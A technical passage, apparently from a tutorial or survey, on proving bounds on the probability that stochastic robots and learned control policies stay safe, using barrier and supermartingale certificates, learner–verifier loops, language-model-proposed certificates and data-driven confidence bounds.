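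Higher degrees hardly help. Doubling the degree from 8 to 16 raises the proven probability by only 0.0007 and leaves it about 0.15 below the true value. Laurenti and Lahijanian attribute this gap to the choice of B and to the slack, which must cover the worst state in the safe set at every step.

We can estimate how much of the loss comes from the constant slack alone. The bound b0 + cT adds c for each step a run takes, so it also holds for runs of varying length, as long as they last T steps on average. An operator who wanted collisions could choose when to stop each run, stopping the drifting robot whenever it came within about 0.19 of the centre and letting it continue when it was nearer a wall. Her runs would still average ten steps, but about 13% of them would end in a collision (again a diffusion estimate). The bound from any certificate with a constant slack must cover these runs too,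 so no choice of B can bring the ten-step bound below about 13%, although the true risk is 1.2%. The degree-16 polynomial's bound of 16% is already close to this limit.

The grid, which gives each cell the risk of its worst point, has no such limit. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, if the safe set is a box cut into equal cells, the grid's answer converges to the true risk from every starting state as the cells shrink. For certificates with a constant slack, they have this result only in special cases, such as a slack of zero.

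A coarse grid can give a poor bound, even though the bound converges as the cells shrink. With 20 cells of width 0.1, the grid gives a worse bound than x², because at every step the calculation in effect moves the robot to the most dangerous point of its cell. Cells a fifth as wide bring the result to 0.975. Running the calculation with the best point of each cell instead of the worst gives a bound from the other side, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much precision the grid loses. Another method needs less computation because it uses one representative point per cell, but its error generally grows in proportion to the number of steps, much as the slack term does.

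The grid's accuracy requires more computation. It involves solving a small optimisation problem for each cell at each step, or about 1,000 problems for 100 cells and ten steps, while a certificate requires solving a single larger problem. In one dimension, the extra computation is easily manageable.

### When errors are corrected

The second robot receives the same pushes but halves its distance from the centre line at every step. This time it starts at the centre. As we saw in the last section, x² gives a vacuous bound after 100 steps, and x⁴ gives a much tighter one.

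With B = x², the average change in B over one step from position x is 0.01 − 0.75x². B therefore rises on average only within about 0.115 of the centre and falls on average everywhere else. Over a long run the rises and falls balance, and the average of x² settles at about 0.013. The c-martingale bound keeps adding 0.01 per step, even though this average stops growing after the first few steps.

At any given step, the chance that the pushes have carried this robot past a wall is below 10⁻¹⁷, so the average time to a collision is more than 10¹⁷ steps. The bound from x² guarantees only that this average is at least 100 steps.

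Other certificates under the same condition give very different horizons:

| Certificate | Slack per step | Steps until the bound reaches 1% | Steps until the bound is vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 27 | 2,778 |
| x⁸ | 0.000005 | about 1,960 | about 196,000 |
| exp(35(x² − 1)) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 6 trillion | about 640 trillion |

The last row uses an exponential that equals 1 at the walls and is almost zero near the centre. At ten decisions a second, it keeps the bound under 1% for some 20,000 years. Its slack is still about 300 times the true risk per step, but a closer figure isn't needed. The number 35 was chosen by trying several values. Somewhat larger values increase the slack, because the function becomes so steep near the walls that the noise raises its average faster than the steering lowers it.

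So x² gives both robots the same slack, 0.01, and almost the same horizon, although one is likely to crash within two minutes and the other would run without crashing for longer than any machine lasts.

An analyst who does not know the true risk can still tell the two cases apart by simulating some runs and averaging B at each step, although this proves nothing about safety. If the average keeps rising at about the rate c, as it does for the drifting robot, the danger is building up and the system needs to change. If the average levels off, the bound is loose because of the certificate's shape, and a flatter function may give a much tighter one.

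### Why the guarantee usually has to end

No method can guarantee safety for all time if, from every safe state, the probability of becoming unsafe within the next m steps is at least p > 0. A run that is still safe then stays safe for the next m steps with probability at most 1 − p, whatever happened earlier. It therefore stays safe through j blocks of m steps with probability at most (1 − p)^j, which tends to zero as j grows.

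Cosner and colleagues give an example in which the controller chooses the next position outright, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added. The safe set runs from −1 to 1. The best choice is always the centre, but even then the chance of failure is about 32% at every step, so about 2% of runs are still safe after ten steps.

In this example, the average next position is the safest point. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, a 2021 paper on control under unbounded noise, states more generally that constraining the average path does not control the tail, the rare large deviations that cause the harm. A barrier certificate avoids this problem because frequent harm would raise the average of B.

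*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) states that with unbounded noise the probability of eventually entering any unsafe region is trivially 1, and concludes that nothing is lost by considering only a finite horizon. The claim about probability holds only if the robot is confined to a bounded area. On an open floor, a robot that drives steadily away from the only obstacle is in less danger with every step. No single positive lower bound p on the chance of entering the unsafe region at each step then holds for all safe states, and the robot may well stay safe forever.

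The argument also gives no information about how long failure takes. The halving robot has at least a 10⁻²³ chance of hitting a wall on the next step from any position, so it will eventually collide. At ten decisions a second, this takes more than 300 million years on average.

If the noise is bounded, a system may be able to stay safe for ever. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume a closed and bounded safe set, continuous dynamics, and independent disturbances that can fall anywhere in a known closed and bounded set. They prove that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of.

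The region is necessary by the block argument. Without one, from every state, some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, there are a single number of steps m and a single probability p > 0 such that the agent leaves within m steps with probability at least p, whatever state it starts from. The probability of staying in the safe set therefore tends to zero as the run gets longer.

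For the halving robot, suppose each push is at most 0.4 in either direction. If the robot starts within 0.8 of the centre, halving brings it within 0.4 and the push adds at most 0.4, so it never leaves that region. If pushes can reach 0.6, the smallest region that would hold the robot extends 1.2 from the centre, beyond the walls, and the robot is certain to hit one eventually.

The result also suggests a way to stop the slack from accumulating. Wu and colleagues split the problem into reaching an invariant region safely within a finite time and staying there. Only the first part carries any risk, so a bound on that risk holds for all future time.

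### Slack that fades

The slack need not be the same at every step. Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2019), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, state the condition for continuous time with a slack c(t) that depends on the time. The risk is then at most the starting value plus the integral of c(t) over the run. In discrete time, the integral becomes a sum:

$$\text{risk} \le b_0 + c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + \dots$$

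If the allowed increases have a finite sum, the bound holds for ever. Suppose the drifting robot is braking, so the standard deviation of its sideways push shrinks by 5% at each step. With B = x², the allowed increase is 0.01 at the first step and is multiplied by 0.9025 at each later step. The increases add up to about 0.103 over an infinite run, slightly more than the 0.1 that ten steps of constant noise would add. The risk of ever hitting a wall is therefore at most 0.0625 + 0.103, or 16.5%.

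A slack that shrinks more slowly can be useful even if its sum is infinite. If the slack at step k is 0.01/k, the total is about 0.11 after 36,000 steps and 0.14 after a million. A constant slack of 0.01 would reach a total of 1 after 100 steps.

The fading has to be a property of the system. If the floor stays equally bumpy and the corridor has walls on both sides, the block argument applies, so no certificate can satisfy the condition with slacks that sum to less than 1 − b0.

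### A function that depends on the time left

The 13% limit on the drifting robot applies to a single function with a constant slack. It does not apply to the time-varying condition of Mazouz and colleagues, which uses a separate function for each number of steps remaining, because that condition does not have to allow for an operator who extends some runs and ends others early.

Separate functions need not mean a separate search for each step. For the drifting robot with i steps remaining, one formula is enough:

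$$B_i(x) = e^{i\theta^2\sigma^2/2}\,\frac{\cosh(\theta x)}{\cosh(\theta)}$$

Here σ is 0.1, θ is a positive number the analyst chooses, and cosh(θx) is the average of e^(θx) and e^(−θx). A Gaussian push multiplies the average of cosh(θx) by exactly e^(θ²σ²/2), and the factor in front is divided by the same amount each time i falls by one. The average therefore never rises, the slack is zero at every step, and each function is at least 1 at and beyond the walls. With θ = 7.6 and ten steps remaining, the value at 0.25 is 0.061, which proves that the risk is at most 6.1%. This bound is less than half the best that any single function with constant slack could achieve.

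The formula suits short runs. At 50 steps, its best bound is about 79%, compared with 56% for x². A more flexible family of functions would give better bounds at both lengths.

Mazouz and colleagues used a computer to search for polynomial barrier certificates. One of their test systems moves 5% further from the centre at each step, with added Gaussian noise. They proved a 97% probability of safety over ten steps using a separate degree-four polynomial for each step, which took 0.14 seconds to compute. With a single degree-30 polynomial, they could prove only 87%, and the computation took 144 seconds.

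At least one of their experiments contains an error, either in the result or in the description of the system. They report a 99% probability of safety over 15 steps for an oscillator whose two state variables must stay between −7 and 7 and may start anywhere between −5 and 5. Under their equations, if both variables start at 5, the second moves to about −7.5 on the first step, which is outside the allowed range. The theorem does not depend on these experiments, but they are the evidence for the size of the improvement.

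The continuous-time certificates in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* also depend on both state and time. Where that paper's converse applies to a polynomial system, searching through certificates of increasing degree will eventually find one that works. The lack of a convergence guarantee is therefore a weakness of the constant-slack condition rather than of certificates in general.

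### Allowing B to rise for a few steps

Some systems move towards danger and back again as part of normal operation. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, adapt a technique from software verification to such cases. They let B rise by up to c on average at each step, provided that it does not rise on average over any k steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{t+k}) \mid x_t = x\right] \le B(x)$$

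Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, use the bound

$$\text{risk at any time} \le k\,b_0 + \frac{c\,k(k-1)}{2}$$

The formula comes from sorting the steps of the run into k groups. With k = 2, one group holds the even steps and the other the odd steps. Within each group B is a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies. The group that begins at step r starts from an average of at most b0 + rc, so the chance that B ever reaches 1 at a step in that group is also at most b0 + rc. Adding these bounds for r = 0 to k − 1 gives the formula, which does not include the horizon T.

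For example, suppose a robot is trying to get from a doorway, past a pillar, to its dock. From the doorway it always goes to the pillar. From the pillar it hits a wall with probability 0.01, docks with probability 0.19, and returns to the doorway with probability 0.8. Once it docks or hits the wall, it stays there. Let B be 0.05 at the doorway, 0.07 at the pillar, 0 in the dock and 1 at the wall.

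B rises by 0.02 on the way to the pillar. Two steps after the agent leaves the doorway, B averages 0.01 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.05, the same as at the start. Two steps after it leaves the pillar, B averages 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.066, which is below 0.07. The condition therefore holds with k = 2 and c = 0.02, and the risk of ever hitting the wall is at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.02, or 12%. The true risk is 0.01/0.20, or 5%. The ordinary bound, 0.05 + 0.02T, is vacuous after 48 steps because it counts the rise in B at every swerve but not the fall when the agent returns.

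In a system this small, one could lower B at the pillar to 0.05, and an ordinary supermartingale would give the exact answer. The k-step condition is useful when the form of B is fixed in advance. Anand, Murali and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of seven states, labelled with numbers from 0 to 10. The chain starts at 0.2, its unsafe state is 10, and it stays safe with probability 0.99. No straight-line function of the label can be a supermartingale certificate for this chain. The average label rises on the first step, so the line would have to be flat or slope downwards, but it must also be higher at 10 than at the start.

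The risk bound grows quickly with k because it includes the starting value k times and the slack roughly k²/2 times. With b0 = 0 and k = 10, a total risk of 1% allows a slack of about 0.00022 per step. That is 22 times the slack allowed for an ordinary run of 1,000 steps, and the bound has no time limit. However, the k-step condition is hard to meet because it requires B not to rise over k steps from any state. Constant Gaussian noise in a bounded corridor therefore rules out any useful bound, as it does with an ordinary supermartingale.

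Oumer and colleagues combine this idea with a second one, which they call interpolation-inspired certificates. These use a set of functions, with different functions covering different stages of the run, and only one of them has to meet the supermartingale requirement. That requirement can be relaxed to the k-step version. The method can succeed with simple functions where no single function of the same form would work.

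According to Mazouz and colleagues, the method loses accuracy because it bounds the chance of harm at separate steps and sums the results. Suppose six functions take over from one another, starting at 0.01 and never rising on average. Summing over the six steps gives a risk bound of 6%, whereas applying Ville's inequality to the whole sequence at once gives 1%. In their tests on the system that moves 5% outwards at each step, interpolation-inspired certificates of degree four proved a 92% probability of safety over five steps, 74% over ten and 35% over 15. The conditions also multiply unknown numbers by unknown functions, so the search is not a convex optimisation problem. Mazouz and colleagues had to repeatedly fix one set of unknowns while solving for the other.

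## Finding a certificate for a trained policy and checking it

For the corridor robot, it was enough to guess a function such as x⁴ and check the condition by hand. A drone has six or more state variables, and if a neural network steers it, nobody can guess the right shape for B, so a computer has to search. Assume that the designer knows the dynamics f and the distribution of the noise w, and that training has finished, so the policy π is a fixed network. Under the c-martingale condition, the search is an optimisation problem:

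$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & b_0 + cT\\
\text{subject to}\quad & B(x)\ge 0 && \text{for every } x\\
& B(x)\ge 1 && \text{for every unsafe } x\\
& B(x)\le b_0 && \text{for every starting } x\\
& \mathbb{E}\left[B(f(x,\pi(x),w))\right]\le B(x)+c && \text{for every safe } x
\end{aligned}
$$

The unknown, B, is a function, and each constraint on it is an inequality that must hold at each of infinitely many states. Methods differ in which functions they allow for B and in how they check all these inequalities with finite computation.

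### Polynomials and noise moments

A sum of squares, such as (x − 1)² + (xy)², is never negative. Sum-of-squares optimisation therefore ensures that a polynomial is non-negative by requiring it to be a sum of squares, a stricter condition that a computer can test. The program lists the monomials (1, x, y, x² and so on) in a vector z and looks for a matrix Q, with no negative eigenvalues, such that the polynomial equals zᵀQz. This search, which Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced in 2004, is a convex problem.

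The expected next value of B must also be a polynomial in x. Multiplying out B makes it one, and the noise then enters only through its moments, the averages of w, w², w³ and so on. For the halving robot with B = x⁴ and pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the odd moments are zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+w\right)^4\right]=\frac{x^4}{16}+\frac{3}{2}x^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]+\mathbb{E}[w^4]=\frac{x^4}{16}+0.015x^2+0.0003$$

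With a slack of 0.00036, the condition simplifies to

$$0.9375\,(x^2-0.008)^2\ge 0$$

A single square proves the inequality for every position in the corridor. The result depends on using the correct moments for the pushes. If large pushes were more common, so that the real pushes had the same variance but twice the fourth moment, the slack would rise to 0.00066 and the 100-step bound would rise from 4% to 7%.

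This algebra requires polynomial dynamics, and a neural network is not a polynomial. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) test a workaround on a network that imitates a pendulum and its neural controller. They divide the states into cells and replace the network in each cell with linear bounds. With 120 cells and a polynomial of degree four, they took eight seconds to prove a 99.9% probability of safety over ten steps.

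The method stops scaling when Q becomes too large. For six variables, Q has 210 rows at degree eight and 924 at degree twelve, and on a six-dimensional drone model the degree-twelve search ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. Obstacles can weaken the bound even in two dimensions. A two-dimensional version of the halving robot had to avoid two squares of width 0.04 inside its safe area. B has to rise to 1 at each square and fall again close by, which is hard for a polynomial, and a degree-30 polynomial proved only a 7.5% probability of safety.

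### One value per cell

The paper's own method divides the safe set into K cells and sets B to a constant in each cell and to 1 outside the safe set. The expected value of B at the next step is then the sum of the cell values, each weighted by the probability of moving to that cell, plus the probability of landing in the unsafe set. The policy network affects this sum only through those probabilities. They vary with the position inside a cell, so the program computes a lower and an upper limit for each and requires the condition to hold for the worst combination of probabilities within those limits.

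In the three-zone corridor, suppose the chance of moving from the centre to near a wall is between 0.08 and 0.12. From near a wall, suppose the chance of contact is also between 0.08 and 0.12, and the chance of staying put is between 0.15 and 0.25. The best value for the near-wall zone is then 0.138, and the slack is 0.0166. The three-step bound from the centre is 5.0%, compared with 3.3% when the probabilities are known exactly.

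Linear-programming duality turns the problem of finding the cell values and the worst combination together into a single linear program, without losing accuracy. It removes the products of unknown values and unknown probabilities that make the problem look non-convex. The computation required can grow as K⁶, where K is the number of cells, so doubling K may multiply it by 64. A faster method keeps a list of bad combinations. It finds the best cell values against that list, adds a worse combination if there is one, and repeats until there is none.

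Gradient descent on the cell values is faster still. It can stop early and still give a valid, though looser, bound, because the program can compute the worst rise for whatever values it has reached. On a two-dimensional system with 2,500 cells, the linear program took 2,898 seconds, the list method 88 and gradient descent 53.

The table compares sum-of-squares certificates with piecewise-constant ones found by gradient descent. The piecewise times include computing the transition probabilities.

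| System, over ten steps | Safety proved by sum of squares | Safety proved by constant cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2D robot, two obstacles | 0.075 in 3 minutes | 0.927 in 1 minute |
| 4D wheeled robot | 0 in 1.5 hours | 0.998 in 34 minutes |
| 6D drone, no obstacles | 0.900 in 2.4 hours | 0.912 in 2.8 hours |
| 6D drone, two obstacles | 0 in 2.4 hours | 0.900 in 2.9 hours |
| 8D drone | 0 in 4.1 hours | 0.560 in 11.6 hours |

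Without obstacles, the two methods do about equally well in six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the simulated probability of safety is about 0.95, far above the proven lower bound of 0.560. The program used 128,000 cells there, but that is only a little more than four divisions per variable. The horizons are also very short. Ten steps cover a tenth of a second for the wheeled robot and the six-dimensional drone, which move in steps of 0.01 seconds.

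A successor paper, *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025), extends the horizon to 50 steps and designs the controller together with the certificate, so it does not certify an already trained network. It proves 98% safety for a two-dimensional system in 2.4 seconds and 95% for a four-dimensional wheeled robot in 66 minutes. For a three-room heating system, the listed values give 94.6%, which the paper rounds up to its target of 95%.

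The wheeled robot's certificate has a starting value of 0.02 and a slack of 0.0006. It is adequate for half a second of driving, but it becomes vacuous after about 1,630 steps, or 16 seconds. A new search with a longer horizon might find a smaller slack.

### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can fit the shape of obstacles more easily than a polynomial can. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* uses a network with three hidden layers of 128 units as the barrier function B. Exact solvers had previously worked only on networks with 20 to 30 neurons in two or three layers, so the paper uses bounds to check its network instead.

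The checking program divides the states and the noise into cells. For each pair of one state cell and one noise cell, it computes a linear function that lies above the next value of B. Averaging these functions over the noise gives an upper limit on the expected next value. The program then splits cells in half and drops those that cannot contain the worst state.

On a two-dimensional polynomial system, this neural certificate proved that the probability of staying safe was at least 99.2%, while the best sum-of-squares polynomial proved 68.1%. On a three-dimensional car model it proved 87.0%, while sum-of-squares search either ran out of memory or proved nothing. Both methods proved more than 99.9% on a linear system, but sum-of-squares search took minutes and the neural method took a few hours. In the two-obstacle test above, a neural certificate matched the piecewise one but took an hour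 instead of a minute.

In continuous time there is no next step to average over. The condition then limits the expected rate of change of B, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, set out. For one state variable with drift a(x) and Gaussian noise of strength s, that rate is

$$a(x)\,B'(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}s^2B''(x)$$

To certify a network here, the program has to bound the network's first and second derivatives over each cell, but it no longer has to average over the noise. The network must also be smooth, which rules out the common ReLU units, whose output has a kink.

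### Reaching a target safely, with no time limit

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for runs that end when the agent reaches a target. For a required probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V with these properties:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 on every starting state.
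- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, V falls by at least ε on average in one step from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

From every starting state, the agent then has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first becoming unsafe. Multiplying V by 1 − p gives the familiar certificate B, whose starting value is at most 1 − p, so the risk is at most 1 − p.

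The other runs reach the target because V falls by at least ε on average at each step. V starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so on average it takes at most 1/ε steps for either the run to reach the target or V to reach 1/(1 − p).

### The learner–verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks, and look for V in a loop:

1. Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy, with a reward for being in the target and a penalty for being in the unsafe set.
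2. The learner places a grid over the state space and trains V on the grid points. Its loss is positive wherever V breaks one of the conditions, and it estimates the expected next value by averaging over sampled noise.
3. The verifier divides the noise into intervals and computes the highest value V could take after a push from each. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an upper limit on the expected next value at each grid point.
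4. The verifier requires this limit to be below V by a margin large enough to cover all the states between grid points. It also bounds V over every cell that touches the starting set or the unsafe set.
5. If a check fails, the states where it failed become new training points, the grid becomes finer, and the loop returns to step 2. It ends with a proof or when time runs out.

The margin in step 4 comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has the constant L_V, moving a distance τ changes V by at most L_V τ. The same move changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, and so changes the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, where L_f is the constant for the dynamics. Adding the two effects on V gives a margin of τK, with

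$$K=L_V\left(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\right)$$

If the condition holds at a grid point with this margin to spare, it holds at every state within τ of that point.

This formula can overstate the change. For the halving robot, the next position is the current one plus a steering correction of −x/2, so L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5. The formula allows the next position to change 1.5 times as fast as the current one, but the next position changes only half as fast, because the steering correction cancels half of any change in the current position.

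A higher required probability of safety makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot has to approach the centre line from up to 0.25 away, with a wall at distance 1, and the designer wants a 99% probability of safety. V must then rise from at most 1 to 100 over a distance of 0.75, so L_V is at least 132 and K at least 330. At a starting state, V is at most 1 and cannot fall by more than 1, so the margin τK must be below 1 and neighbouring grid points can be at most about 0.006 apart. For 99.9999%, V must reach a million and the spacing shrinks to 0.0000006, which takes over three million grid points in one dimension.

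A constant that is too small is the dangerous error, because the verifier may then accept a certificate with violations between grid points. A constant that is too large never produces a false proof, but it makes the verifier reject valid certificates. These failures disappear as the grid gets finer, but the loop runs out of time first. A real violation remains on any grid, because the expected next value is too high at the point itself.

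Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce the Lipschitz constant by training the network to output the logarithm of V. In the corridor, a guarantee of 99.9999% requires the logarithm to rise only from 0 to 13.8, so its slope need not exceed about 18, whereas the slope of V itself must exceed a million. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where that could remove the failure. With these changes, they consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

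### Why low training loss is not a certificate

The learner's loss can fall to zero while the certificate V still violates the barrier condition between training points, because the loss covers only those points. In four dimensions, a box a tenth as wide as the state space in each direction fills one part in 10,000 of the volume. A check at 2,000 random points would miss it 82% of the time. The policy may still steer the agent into the box on every run.

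Sampling the noise can also miss violations. Suppose that from some state the robot has a 0.001 chance of hitting a wall on the next step. This adds 0.001 to the expected next value of B, but about 90% of the time, a sample of 100 next states would include no collision. That increase is 100 times what a 1,000-step run with a 1% risk limit allows per step.

Žikelić and colleagues prove that if V passes the verifier and the Lipschitz constants are below their limits, the loss tends to zero as the number of noise samples grows. But the training curve can look the same for a V that violates the condition between sampled states. The difference appears only when a verifier bounds the condition over whole cells.

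### What the loop has certified

In the 2022 experiments, the policy and V each had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. The loop proved that the agent would reach its target safely with probability 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles.

The loop that produced these figures could change the policy as well as V. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues stopped the initial policy training after 20 rounds instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. A designer who needs to certify a policy exactly as trained should therefore expect lower figures. The fixed policies may still have been safe,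 since the search or the verifier's margin may have caused the failures.

Reinforcement learning often produces a possible certificate as a by-product. Many algorithms learn the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. This is also called a value function, but it is not the risk defined earlier. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function can serve as a certificate if the reward is suitable.

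In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step in the target and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, the current value is γ times the expected value at the next step, so the value rises on average. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a non-negative function that falls on average until the agent reaches the target.

This requires the exact value function. If the agent needs 500 steps on average and γ is 0.99, the function is guaranteed to fall by only about 0.00007 per step, though its value can be as large as 100. A learned approximation with an error larger than that fall could break the condition, so it would need the same checks as any other candidate. The theorems cover only properties that hold with probability one, and the experiments use a small grid world where the values can be computed exactly. Neither yet provides a risk figure for a robot.

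### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can also propose the function. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 100 systems with one to eight dimensions. None of the systems has noise, so a certificate proves that no run becomes unsafe, rather than bounding the probability that one does. In 68 of them, the language model also has to design the controller.

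One example is a two-dimensional system whose distance from the origin shrinks to a hundredth of its previous value at each step. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The squared distance is at most 0.4625 at the start and at least 0.5625 in the unsafe set, so B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe set, as required. B also never rises, because the distance shrinks at each step. Some problems in the set are harder, but this example shows that a high success rate need not mean the problems were difficult.

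With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and GPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues' full framework gives the model a similar solved problem and has it revise its proposal when a check fails. This raised the scores to 90 and 46. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 of its 90 without revision. Both models are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

The framework first tests a proposal on 5,000 sampled points, of which 2,000 come from the general state space, and discards it if any point breaks a condition. Passing this test proves little, as the four-dimensional box showed. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then searches for any state that breaks a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid, regardless of whether a person, a network or a language model proposed it.

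The solver's answer applies only to the formulas it receives. Taheri and colleagues' verifier, which is built on a language model, sometimes replaces functions such as sines with Taylor approximations. Unless the formulas account for the approximation error, the proof is about a slightly different system. It is safer to have a fixed program generate the formulas from the original dynamics, the policy's actual weights and the stated unsafe set. For systems with noise, the program must also use an upper bound on the certificate's expected next value instead of a sample average.

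### States outside the region, and policies that change

A verifier can divide only a bounded region into cells, so the designer has to decide how to treat runs that leave it. The piecewise-constant method sets B to 1 everywhere outside the safe set, which counts every exit as harm. The 2022 paper on neural barrier functions treats a run as stopped when it leaves the region and sets B to 0 there. This makes the noise easier to handle, but the bound then leaves out any harm that occurs outside the region.

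For example, suppose the model of the drifting robot's corridor ends at 1.05 and its unsafe set is the strip from 1 to 1.05. From 0.95, the next push takes the robot into the strip with probability 15% and beyond it with probability 16%. If B is 0 beyond the strip, the certificate leaves out more than half of these collisions. A designer can detect the error by simulating runs and counting every exit from the modelled region as a failure, because the failure rate may then exceed the supposed upper bound. Setting B to at least 1 outside that region corrects the error.

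A certificate applies to only one closed loop, so it may not hold after the policy is retrained. Suppose further training makes the halving robot steer more gently, so that it removes only 10% of its distance from the centre at each step. With B = x⁴, the slack rises from 0.00036 to 0.0020 and the 100-step bound from 4% to 21%. The actual risk is still below 0.2%, so the old 4% bound is still true, but the old certificate no longer proves it. The designer has to run the verifier again after any change to the weights. The old B is a sensible first candidate, because checking it takes less computation than searching for a new one.

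If nobody repeats the check, the change may show up only in the agent's behaviour. Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor for certificates whose environment has changed, and the same test could reveal a changed policy. The monitor bets that B will rise by more than the certificate allows, and it raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100 times the starting value. While the certificate's condition holds, that wealth cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

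In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its goal and at each step moves 0.01 forward or slips back by the same amount. The certificate is the distance to the goal, and it assumes the robot slips a quarter of the time. A monitor that stakes half its wealth at each step multiplies that wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. It raises the alarm after about 50 steps if the robot actually slips half the time. If the robot slips 26% of the time, the alarm takes about 17,000 steps even with the best fixed stake, but the robot reaches the goal after about 1,900.

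## Certifying from data when the dynamics are unknown

The searches in the last section needed formulas for the dynamics and the noise. A designer who has only recordings of the agent must estimate the expected next value of B from them, and the recordings may be misleading. The resulting claim contains two probabilities, as in "the risk of a run is at most 1%, with 95% confidence".

### Risk and confidence

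The risk ε is about future runs of the agent. The confidence level 1 − δ is about the data behind the claim.

Suppose the corridor robot completes 299 independent test runs without touching a wall. If its true risk were above 1%, the probability of this result would be below 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. The designer can therefore claim a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If many teams each collected 299 runs of this robot and followed the same rule, at most 5% of them would make a false claim. This does not mean that the robot's risk has a 95% probability of being below 1%, since that probability would also depend on how common safe robots were to begin with.

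The same 299 runs support other claims, such as a risk of at most 2.3% with 99.9% confidence. Lowering the risk bound takes much more extra data than raising the confidence. Claiming a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence takes 688 clean runs, while a bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995.

The confidence level applies to one test of one policy. If a designer trains 100 policies, each with a risk just above 1%, and gives each the 299-run test, about five will pass and be falsely certified as having a risk of at most 1%. To keep the chance of any false certification at 5%, the designer has to test each policy at a confidence of 99.95%, which takes 757 clean runs per policy.

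A very small ε is also of limited use if δ is large. Suppose a user will deploy the agent only if it passes. If the true risk is at most ε, the chance that the agent passes and then fails on its next run is at most ε. If the true risk is higher, that chance is at most δ, because the agent passes with probability at most δ. Before anyone collects data, the user can therefore bound the chance only by the larger of ε and δ, which is 5% if ε is one in a million and δ is 5%.

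### How model error adds up

A designer who estimates the transition kernel can account for its error in the slack. Let P be the true kernel and P̂ the estimate. Their L1 distance at a state x is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Suppose this distance is at most η at every state, and that B lies between 0 and 1. (Capping a certificate at 1 does not break the c-martingale condition.) Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, subtracting 1/2 from B leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

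$$\left|\sum_{x'}\left(P-\hat P\right)B(x')\right|=\left|\sum_{x'}\left(P-\hat P\right)\left(B(x')-\tfrac12\right)\right|\le\frac{\eta}{2}$$

The inequality holds because B − 1/2 is never larger than 1/2 in size. If the certificate has slack ĉ under the estimated kernel, its slack under the true one is at most ĉ + η/2, so

$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps}\le b_0+\hat cT+\frac{T\eta}{2}$$

If the data show with confidence 1 − δ that the true kernel is within η of the estimate at every state, the bound holds with the same confidence. It holds simultaneously for every certificate, including one the designer chose after seeing the data.

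In the three-zone corridor, suppose the estimate gives a robot near a wall a 0.10 chance of touching it and a 0.70 chance of returning to the centre, when the true chances are 0.12 and 0.68. The L1 distance is 0.04, so the slack may grow by up to 0.02. It grows by the full 0.02 here because the misplaced probability moves from a zone where B is 0 to one where B is 1. The three-step bound from the centre rises from 3.3% to 9.3%, although the true risk rises only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The bound rises more because it adds 0.02 at every step, while the error affects the true risk only when the robot is near a wall.

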